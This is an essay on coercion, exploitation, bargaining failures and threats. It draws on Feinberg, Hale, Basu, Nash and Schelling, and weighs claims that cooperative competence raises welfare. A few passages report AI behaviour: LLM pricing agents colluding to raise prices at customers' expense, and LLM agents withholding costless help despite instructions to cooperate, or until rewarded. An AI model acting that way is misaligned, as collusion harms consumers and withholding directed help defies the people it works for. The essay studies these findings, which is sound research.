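The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that an offer can coerce someone even if the person making it didn't cause her predicament. In his best-known example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for the treatment a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill or the woman poor, but Feinberg thought that he coerces her because he arranges her options so that she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable.

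The opposing argument is that the child would have died without him. He has added an option to those she already had, and if she takes it, she presumably thinks it better than the alternative. Feinberg's account also has strange implications because it relies heavily on how much pressure the recipient feels. An extremely tempting offer could be coercive, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back if that person were terrified of it.

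Those who deny that the millionaire coerces the woman can still object that he exploits her, meaning that he takes unfair advantage of her position. A bargain can be exploitative and still benefit both parties. If the owner of the tool had to accept a price of 4.10, she would gain 0.10 and the buyer would gain 5.90, so the sale would still be a Pareto improvement. The philosopher Daniel Lyons described a hard bargain as one in which the stronger party gets far more than the minimum he would have accepted and the weaker party gets hardly more than hers. But an unequal division cannot fully explain exploitation, because the woman might gain far more from her child's survival than the millionaire gains from sex, and he would still be exploiting her.

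Exploitation can also make an agreement unenforceable. Suppose a passer-by who could easily rescue a drowning man offers to do so in exchange for the man's life savings. Zimmerman thinks the man's promise is probably as void as it would be if the passer-by had pushed him in, though the passer-by would have coerced him only in the second case. So a court that refuses to enforce a bargain has not necessarily decided that one party coerced the other.

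### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad condition

Garnett argues that people disagree about such offers because they use the idea of coercion to answer different questions. They may want to know whether someone acted wrongly, whether the other person deserves blame, or whether an agreement is binding. He thinks a moralised account is roughly right for those purposes. But they may also want to know whether someone's life is going worse because she has to act on another person's will. He argues that this can be true even when nobody has violated her rights.

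His account of this bad condition has three requirements. The person acts because she believes that doing so is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad. Someone else has deliberately got her to act by helping to make this true or by making her believe it. And that other person's reasons for wanting her to act are not simply the reasons that move her. If you give a painkiller to someone in agony because you want to relieve her pain, she may have no other way to relieve it, but she is not subject to a foreign will because you both want the same thing.

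Garnett applies this to a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price. The buyer is not responsible for the seller's poverty and has no duty to give him money, so on a moralised account he doesn't coerce him. But the seller acts to avoid starvation, and the buyer gets him to sell for that reason to obtain a kidney. The seller's life therefore contains the bad condition, even if the sale improves his life overall. Garnett says the seller would be just as coerced if the buyer offered a million dollars, though exploitation would be much harder to claim.

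This explains why robbery seems such a clear case of coercion. The robber wrongs his victim and also subjects her to his will. The kidney sale involves only the bad condition, while the customs official wrongs the traveller without really controlling him. People deciding whether to enforce a contract will judge these cases differently from people considering how someone's life is going.

The explanation is more convincing than the claim that the kidney buyer coerces the seller in the same sense as a robber. The buyer supposedly helps to make the sale the seller's only escape from starvation, but before the offer the seller had no escape. Garnett also accepts that if two employers make a worker equally acceptable offers, he is not subject to the will of either, because he could work for the other. So a job could stop being coercive just because someone else offered an identical one. Garnett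 replies that critics of capitalism can accept that competition between employers reduces coercion. That is plausible as a claim about power, but the second offer doesn't change what the worker has to do all day or what he earns.

It is better to keep the two ideas apart when comparing welfare. A robbery leaves the victim worse off than if they had never met the robber, but the kidney sale does not leave the seller worse off, at least by the seller's own judgement.

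### Blackmail

Blackmail is a puzzle because the blackmailer may threaten to do something he is entitled to do. Suppose a man learns of a woman's affair and threatens to tell her husband unless she pays him. If he is free to tell the husband, he proposes nothing wrongful, so his proposal does not meet the first part of Wertheimer's test for coercion. He appears to be selling his silence, but few people would regard this as an ordinary sale.

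According to Kiener, some moralised theories count threats as coercive if they unduly connect a permitted act to a demand. An example is a threat to report someone's crimes unless she enrols in a clinical trial. This gives the right answer in that case but leaves open which connections are undue, since employers also make wages conditional on work and nobody thinks this alone is blackmail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a more informative explanation by the philosopher Stephen White. He argues that the blackmailer makes his victim responsible for whether he carries out his threat, a responsibility she shouldn't have to bear. The same explanation applies to someone who threatens to harm himself unless his partner stays. Grant Lamond instead argues that the wrong lies in proposing to do something *because* the other person doesn't want it. The entry objects that some deliberate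 unkindness, such as seating a social rival between two bores at dinner, needs no special justification.

Subtraction also explains why the blackmailer is making a threat. Without him, the woman would have both her money and her secret, so refusing him leaves her worse off than if he had never appeared. The tool's owner, by contrast, is no worse off for refusing the buyer. This comparison doesn't require judging whether the blackmailer is allowed to reveal the affair.

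The case is less clear if he is a journalist who was going to publish the story anyway and offers to drop it for a fee. Without his proposal the story would have appeared, but it would not have if he had never investigated her. The slave owner example has the same ambiguity. Someone can also be worse off because of another person without being coerced by them. A rival bidder at an auction may make you pay more, but he doesn't coerce you, because he isn't proposing to harm you if you refuse him something.

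### Hale's argument about property

The same disagreement affects judgements about whole systems of law. *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (Cato Unbound, 2007) describes a questionnaire in which the economist Daniel Klein asked the 659 economists who had signed a statement in favour of raising the American minimum wage whether they considered the minimum-wage law coercive. Of the 95 who replied, more than half said it was not coercive in any significant sense. Klein disagrees because the state threatens physical force against employers who pay less. His respondents were a small, self-selected group of supporters, so their answers are weak evidence of what economists in general think.

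In 1923 the American legal theorist Robert Hale had used the same kind of reasoning against people who thought of the market as free from coercion. If a law is coercive because the state will enforce it, then property law is coercive too. The police will stop a hungry man from taking bread from a shop without the owner's consent. To get consent he needs money, and if he owns nothing, he must earn it by working for someone who owns property. The employer can therefore threaten to withhold wages, though the worker can also threaten to withhold labour that the employer needs. Hale concluded that the two coerce each other, and that the terms of their bargain depend on how much pressure each can apply. On this view, a minimum-wage law changes the balance of coercion in a relationship that was already coercive.

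Hale's conclusion is hard to avoid if every act of prevention counts as coercion. A baker who locks his door prevents a hungry man from eating, just as a kidnapper prevents a man from reaching better jobs.

Friedrich Hayek, the economist and political philosopher, defended a narrower view in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He thought one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so completely that, to avoid a greater evil, she must serve his ends instead of following her own plan. On this view, a famous painter who charges a very high fee coerces nobody, because people can live without his portraits. But the owner of the only spring in an oasis could coerce settlers who depend on its water. Hayek thus allowed that a monopolist could coerce people by withholding his own property, which Nozick's later account would rule out if the monopolist acted within his rights. Unlike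 Hale, Hayek required that the monopolist control something essential that nobody else can supply.

Hale's argument has recently become popular again with progressive scholars of law and political economy and with "post-liberal" conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticises this revival in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). He points out that the law lets people exclude others from their bodies as well as their property, so by Hale's reasoning, anyone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it.

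A follower of Hale could accept this and say that the coercion is justified, but then calling an arrangement coercive would no longer be a reason to criticise it. Zwolinski thinks the libertarian alternative fails because it counts too little as coercion. If trade within everyone's rights is voluntary by definition, a libertarian cannot appeal to coercion to explain why workers are better off with many employers than with one.

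He proposes instead to describe coercion without moral terms and then judge how much it matters. In his view, markets always involve some coercion, but it matters less when people have good alternatives, their vital interests are safe and no one holds too much power. Coercion is therefore worrying in a company town but often not in a competitive market with a decent safety net. This is a sensible way to compare markets, but a reader of his post noticed that his definition restricts coercion to people who exercise institutionally backed power. That excludes the bandit, who is supposed to be the paradigm case. Judging how much coercion matters also requires a baseline, which here means what the company town's residents could do if the company behaved differently.

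### What a test of voluntariness must specify

Like Basu, the political economist Michael Munger complains that economists take voluntariness for granted. He uses the word "euvoluntary" for exchange that is truly voluntary.

The most useful baseline for judging gains and losses is the position the recipient would be in if the proposer had neither done nor threatened anything to make refusal worse for her. The comparison must start early enough to count the kidnapping as well as the job offer. An exchange is then involuntary if someone accepts it because the other party has made refusing worse, or threatens to. By this test, the woman with the wallet, the slave and the suspect facing the police officer are all coerced, although the officer is justified. The woman who accepts the millionaire's offer is not coerced, but she may still have a serious complaint of exploitation.

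The test for coercion has to depend on what the recipient believes as well as what is true. Otherwise, the robber with the toy gun would not be a coercer. Some false beliefs are the recipient's own mistakes, so only those the proposer caused should count. The test also needs a threshold, which can be low when the question is about welfare. The traveller who paid the customs official is $100 poorer than if the official had left him alone, which is enough to record a loss.

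Finally, the test needs a list of what people may withhold from one another. Without one, a baker who withholds bread from a hungry man until he pays would be making him worse off, and every sale of bread would count as coerced. An economist can use existing property law as the list, but whether she finds an exchange voluntary will then depend on that law. If the baker had stolen his flour from the hungry man, for example, the same sale at the same price would no longer look voluntary.

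## Why cooperation is said to guarantee welfare gains

If neither party to an exchange has made refusal worse for the other, it seems obvious that both will gain from it. Dafoe and colleagues go further and write that better cooperative skills should "by definition" improve the welfare of those who cooperate. This confuses what the word "cooperation" means with what happens when people make agreements.

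If "cooperation" means joint action that benefits everyone who takes part, then cooperation benefits its parties by definition. Two farmers who pool their savings to dig a well and find no water have not cooperated in this sense. If cooperation only requires the parties to seek each other's benefit, the farmers did cooperate, and they lost their savings. The strict definition makes the claim true but doesn't help the farmers, because they can't know whether they are cooperating until they have dug the well.

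*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines cooperation as the negotiation by which a society settles on beneficial patterns of behaviour and avoids harmful ones. Competition between bakers could then be part of cooperation if it led to cheaper bread. This definition requires a benefit to society rather than to the parties, but cooperation is still beneficial by definition.

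The more useful claim is that people gain from the agreements they actually make. It follows from four premises, the last of which extends the conclusion to everyone else:

1. Each party could refuse without anyone imposing a cost on her for refusing.
2. Each party accepts only if the agreement will leave her better off than refusing.
3. Everyone does what they agreed to do.
4. The agreement affects nobody else.

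If people can freely refuse an agreement, judge it correctly and keep their word, each ends up better off than if nobody had proposed it. If the agreement also doesn't affect outsiders, it is a Pareto improvement. The sale of the tool for 7 met all these conditions, and the buyer and seller each gained 3.

### Refusing, judging and keeping the deal

Powell (1996) observes that in voluntary exchange nobody can compel a buyer to pay more than the good is worth to him. People therefore bargain only when they believe that both sides may gain. The gunman's victim lacks this protection. She correctly judges that handing over the wallet is better than being shot, the gunman keeps his word, and nobody else is affected. The only premise that fails is the freedom to refuse, and she ends up 6 worse off than if she had never met him.

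Basu describes a less visible way to penalise refusal, through a third person. Suppose a labourer gains 5 a year by trading with the village merchant. A landlord offers him a job that would leave him 4 worse off, and says he will stop trading with the merchant if the merchant deals with a labourer who has refused the job. If the merchant values the landlord's custom more than the labourer's, the labourer would lose 5 by refusing, so he accepts and loses 4. Basu thinks the landlord has coerced the labourer, even though the landlord has only used his right to choose his trading partners. The example shows that people can lose by a contract even when everyone acts within their rights.

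People also make mistakes. If the tool has a hidden crack and is worth only 1 to the buyer, he loses 6 by paying 7 for it, whether or not the seller knew about the crack. Others know all the facts but regret the agreement later. According to Basu, John Stuart Mill was troubled by the case of a poor man who sells himself into slavery for a regular supply of food. In 1848 Mill argued that the law should not allow very long contracts, because people cannot judge their own well-being so far ahead. Basu finds this rather arbitrary. It is hard to say how long is too long, but a man who signs away the rest of his life cannot correct his mistake the way a customer who dislikes a loaf can, by going to another baker the next day.

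Some people accept agreements that they know to be bad for them, because what they prefer is not always what makes their lives go best. The owner of the tool might sell it to her brother for 2 because he needs it for his work. She gets what she wants, but her own welfare falls unless her pleasure in helping him makes up the difference.

Even good judgement guarantees only an expected gain. Suppose the buyer knows the tool has an 80% chance of being sound and worth 10 to him, and a 20% chance of being worthless. Its expected value to him is 8, so he sensibly pays 7. He ends up either 3 better off or 7 worse off. Likewise, most people who insure their houses against fire never make a claim and would have had more money without the policy, but they weren't necessarily wrong to buy it.

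Economic theory often requires only that people expect not to lose by cooperating, not that they never lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, treat a bargaining procedure as acceptable to a trader if he expects not to lose by it once he knows what the object is worth to him. In one procedure they construct, the buyer may have to pay even when he doesn't get the object.

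The argument also assumes that people keep their agreements. Suppose the owner and the buyer of the tool live in different towns and agree that she will post the tool the same day he posts his 7. The table gives each person's gain or loss compared with making no deal.

| | He sends the money | He keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the tool | She gains 3, he gains 3 | She loses 4, he gains 10 |
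| She keeps the tool | She gains 7, he loses 7 | Neither gains or loses |

If he pays, she gets 7 by keeping the tool and only 3 by sending it. If he doesn't pay, she avoids a loss of 4 by keeping it. So she does better to keep the tool whatever he does, and he does better to keep his money for the same reason. If both do so, they miss a joint gain of 6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues point out that better information would not help, since both parties already know everything relevant.

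It would help if the owner could commit to sending the tool if and only if the buyer sends the money. He would then have to choose between gaining 3 and gaining nothing, so he would pay. An unconditional commitment would be useless, because he could get the tool and keep his money. She might make the conditional commitment by leaving the tool with a trusted friend who releases it when the money arrives. More often people rely on courts, so force helps to make many voluntary agreements work.

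### People outside the agreement

A price-fixing cartel can meet every condition except the one about outsiders. Suppose two bakers can each bake loaves for 2 apiece. Six of their ten customers value a loaf at 6, and the other four value it at 4. Competition keeps the price close to 2, and the customers gain 32 between them. The bakers then freely agree to charge 6, correctly expecting to gain, and both keep the agreement. They sell six loaves and share a profit of 24, while the customers lose the whole 32. Total welfare falls by 8 because four customers go without a loaf that they value at 4 and that costs only 2 to bake.

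Criminals can benefit from cooperation in the same way. Dafoe and colleagues mention cryptocurrencies, hidden websites and associated reputation systems. A rating system can help a buyer of stolen card numbers find a reliable thief, which benefits both of them and harms the cardholders.

Software can also collude. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) cites a demonstration that pricing agents based on large language models can set prices above the competitive level on their own, at customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that attributing intent to simple trading programs may be difficult. Existing laws against collusion may therefore not cover them. *CoopEval* (2026), a study of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, warns that the same methods could damage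 collective welfare if the agents disregard everyone else.

Basu argues that contracts can harm people even when no single contract does. Until the 1930s, American firms commonly made new workers sign yellow-dog contracts, which required them to give up the right to join a union. If one worker signs, she presumably thinks the job is worth it, and nobody else notices a difference. But if thousands sign, many firms will offer such contracts, and jobs that allow union membership may come with much worse terms. Workers who care strongly about unions would then be worse off. Basu thinks this could justify the law that banned yellow-dog contracts in 1932.

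To show that this is logically possible, he constructs a game with infinitely many workers. Part of each worker's welfare depends on whether she signs. The other part is high if a finite number of workers sign and low if infinitely many do. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so no worker's signature affects anyone else's welfare. But if every second worker signs, this part of everyone's welfare drops from high to low. If the drop is larger than what the signers gain by signing, a ban makes everyone better off, including the signers.

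Real workforces are finite, so Basu offers another version based on differences too small to notice. Most people can taste an extra spoonful of sugar in their coffee but not an extra grain. Basu imagines three workers who sign one after another. Each signature is a Pareto improvement because it benefits the signer and makes no noticeable difference to the other two. Yet all three workers would prefer that nobody signed than that they all did.

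There is a simpler explanation for finite groups. Suppose each of 1,000 workers gains 5 by signing but causes every other worker to lose 0.01, a total loss of 9.99. If all of them sign, each gains 5 and loses 9.99. On this explanation, each contract does affect outsiders, but too little for them to notice. Basu denies that his case is an ordinary effect on third parties, because in his games a single contract has no effect on them at all. In either case, a government that examined contracts one at a time would approve them all and miss the harm. Basu accepts that he has shown only a possibility, and that economists would still need a realistic model of how yellow-dog contracts affect other workers.

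### Efficiency and fairness in markets

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is a more formal argument that voluntary exchange has good results. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys and sells what suits them best at the going prices, and supply equals demand for every good. According to the theorem, the outcome is Pareto optimal, which means that no feasible change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

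The theorem usually rests on strong assumptions. Nobody is big enough to influence prices, which excludes the bakers' cartel. Everything that affects anyone's welfare has a market and a price, so a factory cannot pollute a river for free. Buyers know what they are buying, people keep their contracts and nobody steals. People can always benefit from a little more of something. Real markets can work well without meeting all these conditions, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

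The conclusion is also only about efficiency. If one woman owns 99 of a village's 100 loaves and a hungry man owns the last one, the allocation is Pareto optimal as long as she values her 99th loaf, because any redistribution would make her worse off. The theorem also holds regardless of how people came to own what they bring to market. If robbers took half the village's property, a competitive market the next day would still reach a Pareto optimal outcome, even with the robbers trading what they stole.

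Basu therefore accepts that Pareto improvements are desirable but denies that every Pareto optimal outcome is. Some economies have one competitive equilibrium in which wages are so low that parents send their children to work, and another in which wages are high and the children stay at home. Both are Pareto optimal, so the theorem gives no reason to choose the low-wage one. If a government bans child labour, employers need more adult workers, wages rise, and the economy may move to the high-wage one. Banning just one child from working would lower that family's income without affecting wages.

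People also object to unfair terms in single agreements that benefit both sides. In an English case decided in 1903, the master of a ship in danger had asked a tug for help. The tug's master demanded £1,000, an enormous sum at the time, and refused to help for less. The ship's master accepted but later went to court, which set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. The tug had not caused the danger, and the ship's master presumably thought the rescue was worth £1,000.

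### Agreements that people fail to make

Haggling can also fail because each party usually knows what the object is worth to herself but not to the other. The seller has a reason to exaggerate its value to her, and the buyer has a reason to pretend he hardly wants it. If both do so, they may fail to make a trade that would have benefited them both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under certain conditions, any bargaining procedure will sometimes fail to produce a trade even though the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The result holds when the two valuations are private and independent, and each could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges must overlap, so that neither party can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Either party must also be free to decline to take part if he expects to lose, and no outsider may add money.

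The proof covers every possible way of bargaining because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, we can imagine a broker who asks both parties for their true valuations and then makes the moves they would have made themselves. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, he could also have gained by changing his own moves in the original game. So the proof only needs to consider procedures in which neither party gains by lying. But to remove the incentive to lie, a procedure has to let each party keep some of what he could have gained by lying, and together these amounts exceed the gains from trading.

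Their main example shows how much the parties might lose. Suppose each party values the object at some amount between 0 and 1, and every amount is equally likely. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one such procedure, both name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 will ask for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 will offer about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

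The best procedure leads to a trade in about 28% of cases, although a trade would be worthwhile in 50%. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. To get the rest, they would need an outside subsidy of at least 1/6 per bargain, which equals the total expected gains from efficient trading.

The result has limits. Suppose the seller values the object at either 1 or 4, and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3. If they agree to trade at 2 whenever both are willing, they will make every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that extra money is worth the same to a person whatever else she has. They find that efficient trade is then usually possible if people's private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset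 Bilateral Trading*, finds that when each party owns one of two different assets, they can trade efficiently only if the assets are worth more together than separately.

*The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite) shows that, under the best trading rules, the expected inefficiency of an ordinary market shrinks as the number of traders grows. But *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that when everyone in a group has to agree to a single decision, the probability of agreeing to a worthwhile change falls to zero as the group grows, provided that its members' valuations are private and independent. In one of the paper's examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the change is worthwhile.

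*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains the result with a town that wants to pay a factory to pollute less. Those who suffer most should pay most, so each resident can save money by claiming to suffer less than she does. In a village of five, her lie might ruin the deal and leave her with the pollution, but in a town of 50,000 it will almost certainly make no difference, so she has little reason to tell the truth. When everyone reasons like this, the town cannot raise the money. If the residents have a right to clean air instead, the factory must compensate each of them, and they all exaggerate their suffering until production is no longer profitable.

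Neeman proposes dividing the right. The factory may pollute up to some intermediate level, and any resident can veto anything above it. A resident then doesn't know whether she will pay for cleaner air or receive compensation for dirtier air, so she has less reason to lie in either direction. Where this fails, Neeman suggests compulsory arbitration, which would make some people accept an agreement slightly worse for them than insisting on their rights. A small amount of coercion might then produce gains that voluntary bargaining could not.

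Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar conclusion for procedures that ignore who holds which preferences. As groups grow, either hardly anything changes or some members lose something they had a right to keep. They mention American oil fields, where separate owners of the land above a single deposit could gain by running the field as one unit. In 1975, more than a century after oil was discovered in the United States, owners had still not fully combined as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas, although they generally agreed that combining was efficient.

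Cooperation can also fail when no one has private information. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, assume that everyone knows everything relevant and can sign binding agreements. They still find that everyone joins a single agreement only in some cases. In others, people form separate coalitions and provide too little of a good that they all want.

All of this is consistent with the claim that people gain from the agreements they make. But the right to refuse, which protects each person from a bad agreement, also lets one person block an agreement that would benefit everyone else. A society that used only unanimous agreements would therefore miss many gains.

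### Whether better cooperators would raise welfare

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to raise welfare broadly. They argue first that more cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. If the new skills are widespread, they think it plausible that the direct benefits will usually outweigh this harm. Their second, separate argument is that improvements in coercive skill will largely cancel out.

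An indirect effect can still be larger than a direct one. The cartel, for example, gave the bakers 24 but cost their customers 32. But the hypothesis is about widely shared skills, so suppose the customers also learn to cooperate. They could jointly offer the bakers 28 to bring the price back down to 2. The bakers would get 4 more than from the cartel, and the customers would keep 4 instead of nothing. Total welfare would return to its old level, but the customers would be 28 worse off than they were under competition.

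Two bakers can also cooperate more easily than a million customers can. Each customer could save money by claiming that she hardly eats bread, like the residents who understate how much they suffer from smoke. Equal improvements in skill might therefore help small groups with a lot to gain more than large groups whose members each lose a little. Better negotiators would not solve this, because Mailath and Postlewaite's result does not depend on how well people bargain. Technology that let people prove what something was worth to them might solve it, because valuations would no longer be private. So the effect of broad gains in competence depends partly on which skills improve.

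People or machines may also fail to use their skills. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents based on language models could help each other without losing anything themselves. Some did not help even when the researchers told them to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less than weaker ones. Clear instructions on how to do the task helped some models that had struggled with it. Others understood the task but withheld help until they received a tiny reward. The hypothesis is about competence, so it must also assume that people or machines able to cooperate will usually do so.

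Their third argument, the only empirical one, comes from history. Single cells joined into multicellular organisms, individual insects formed colonies, and human tribes grew into cities, states and eventually a global economy. Dafoe and colleagues infer that larger cooperative structures have tended to be more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, and that better cooperative skills will probably favour cooperation that includes more people.

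This is reasonable evidence that large cooperative structures survive and spread, but weaker evidence about welfare, because an effective group need not be good for its members. An ant colony can flourish although most of its workers never reproduce, and a state can win wars by conscripting people who would rather not fight. Dafoe and colleagues think that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. If so, some groups grew because they were better at defeating their neighbours. Historically, many people became part of a larger state only because an army conquered them.

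## How threats change the terms of an agreement

An army can win land or tribute for a state without fighting if a weaker country's leaders expect to lose a war. Threats can also change the terms of agreements that both sides had good reason to make anyway, such as a trade or a partnership.

### Deterrence and compellence

Schelling classified threats by their purpose. Deterrence is meant to stop someone from doing something, as when a farmer warns a stranger not to cross his fence. Compellence is meant to make someone act or give something up, as when a gunman demands a wallet.

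Many scholars of international relations think compellence is harder than deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects four explanations. Schelling thought compellent threats are less believable because the state making them has to move first. Giving in to a compellent demand may also invite another, which is less of a danger for a government that complies with a deterrent threat by not acting. Public surrender is humiliating, and people may fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

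Whether a threat counts as deterrence or compellence depends on what counts as the existing situation, much as the distinction between threats and offers depends on a baseline. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan. Americans regarded this as deterrence, but from Beijing's point of view the threats compelled China to accept the division of its country. Sechser avoids such disputes by looking only at the physical situation when a state makes its threat. A state that seizes an island and then warns the previous owner to stay away is therefore practising deterrence, although the previous owner would probably disagree. This rule makes cases easier to classify.

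### Why a threat needs an assurance

Schelling pointed out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target also understands "And if you stop I won't." Otherwise, the target has no reason to stop.

Suppose the woman in the robbery thinks the gunman will shoot her with probability t if she refuses and a if she complies. Her expected loss is 20t if she refuses and 6 + 20a if she complies, so she does better to comply only if t − a is greater than 0.3. The threat will therefore fail if she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will shoot her even if she complies, no matter how reliably he shoots people who refuse. It will also fail if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that he would shoot her for refusing, even if he never harms anyone who complies.

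A coercer can also break his assurance by making further demands after the target complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that this is a problem for powerful states. A powerful state's threats are more believable because it could fight at less risk, but its assurances are less believable because the same strength would let it back new demands later.

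A lack of credible assurances is one explanation for some American failures at coercion. In 2002 and 2003 Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands over weapons if he thought the United States would try to overthrow him regardless. Muammar al-Gadhafi of Libya sought and received assurances that it would not try to overthrow him before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, which probably made later American assurances less credible.

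*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) calls the conflict between the two requirements the "assurance dilemma" and studies it in efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. But in Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus's model, presented in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, states need assurances only when war would otherwise result. Threats are useful much more often, because there is usually a range of agreements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can secure one that is better for the state that makes it.

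### Nash's bargaining solution

How much better depends on what each side can do to the other. The American mathematician John Nash provided the standard way to calculate this. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he considered two rational people who know each other's preferences and can both gain from an agreement. From a few general assumptions, including that they waste nothing and that people in identical positions get the same, he derived a single solution. As *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) sets it out, the parties choose the agreement that maximises

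(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are what they get from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

If they can divide a joint gain of S however they like, this product is largest when both gain the same amount over the no-agreement point. Each therefore receives her no-agreement payoff plus half of whatever remains, so party 1 gets

d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Party 2 gets (S + d₂ − d₁)/2, so Party 1 can increase her share by raising her own no-agreement payoff, d₁, or by lowering Party 2's, d₂.

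*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends this theory to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and these choices determine d₁ and d₂.

Suppose two shopkeepers, Ann and Ben, could earn an extra 10 between them by sharing a delivery van. If they don't agree, each earns 0 extra. Now suppose Ann can pay someone 1 to damage Ben's shop, and Ben cannot retaliate. The table shows the result without a threat and with two threats of different sizes.

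| Ann's threat | No agreement: Ann, Ben | Agreement: Ann, Ben | Gain of each over no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| Damage of 6 | −1, −6 | 7.5, 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Damage of 14 | −1, −14 | 11.5, −1.5 | 12.5 |

With the smaller threat, Ben still gains from having met Ann, but only half as much as he would have without any threat. With the larger one, he ends up 1.5 worse off than if they had never met, because he gives her the whole benefit of the van and pays her 1.5 on top. Yet both are 12.5 better off than if they had failed to agree. As in the robbery, a larger threat makes complying look better compared with refusing.

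Ben falls below zero when the threatened damage, minus what it would cost Ann to inflict, is greater than the joint gain, which here means any damage above 11. A larger gain from sharing the van would raise that threshold, so a threat of a given size is more likely to push Ben below zero when the joint gain is small. An outside option would also protect him. If he could move his shop out of Ann's reach at a cost of 1, he would refuse any agreement that left him with less than −1.

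A robbery produces no joint gain, so S = 0. With a threatened harm of 20 and no cost to the gunman, the formula gives him 10. The wallet holds only 6, so he takes all of it.

The best threat is the one with the largest gap between the harm to the other player and the harm to the player making it, so it is not necessarily the most damaging one. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this solution that covers any number of players. With two players, each gets half of the largest possible joint total plus half of the payoff difference she can guarantee in her favour when they oppose each other. Ann therefore does better with a threat that would lower Ben's payoff by 14 and her own by 1, a difference of 13, than with one that would lower his by 20 and hers by 10, a difference of 10.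 She gains nothing from a threat that would harm both equally.

### What the solution assumes

If Ben refuses, Ann has to pay 1 to wreck his shop, and by then she has nothing to gain from it. Nash's solution assumes she would do it anyway. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to people who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game. Nash's solution is therefore more plausible for neighbouring shopkeepers than for strangers on a street.

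Nash also assumed that an agreement binds both sides, so Ben need not worry that Ann will ask for more next week. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), one of the axioms behind the 1953 solution is that a player can never benefit from having fewer strategies. That is reasonable when agreements are binding. When they aren't, Ann might do better if she could damage the shop only once, because Ben could then pay her without fearing another demand. Cebul et al.'s argument about powerful states depends on the possibility that a player can gain from having fewer options, which Nash's theory rules out.

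### Why people carry out threats

In Nash's solution, nobody carries out a threat because both parties are fully informed and prefer to agree. In practice, people sometimes do carry out their threats after a refusal, by shooting someone, setting off a bomb or wrecking a shop.

Bluffing gives targets a reason to refuse. Even if the robbery victim is sure the gunman will spare her for complying, she should comply only if she thinks there is at least a 30% chance that he will shoot her for refusing. If most robbers are bluffing, she may sensibly refuse and still be shot by one who is not.

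Coercers also have to guess how much their targets will give up. Suppose half of a coercer's targets would give up as much as 4 and the other half as much as 12, he cannot tell them apart, and he loses 1 each time he punishes a refusal. If he demands 4, everybody complies. If he demands 12, half of them comply and he punishes the rest, so he gets an average of 5.5 per target. He therefore demands 12, even though half of his targets will refuse. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, greater power leads to riskier demands through this kind of reasoning.

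Concern for reputation can make both sides willing to fight, and each might be right to, given what it expects to gain later. A believable threat raises Ann's share from 5 to 11.5, so wrecking Ben's shop, which costs her 1, would be worthwhile if it made just one later partner believe her threats. Ben loses 12.5 more by refusing than by giving in, but he would gain 13 if refusing persuaded his next two partners to offer him 5 instead of −1.5.

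Finally, both sides may commit themselves before either knows what the other has done. In Nash's negotiation game, the parties choose their threats and then state their demands at the same time. If Ann and Ben each demand 7.5 of the 10, they cannot both get it, so they carry out their threats. A government may try to discourage kidnappers by refusing to pay ransoms, but this protects a hostage only if the kidnapper knows about the policy before he commits himself. If he has already promised his followers that he will kill her unless someone pays, he and the government may both keep their commitments, in which case she dies.

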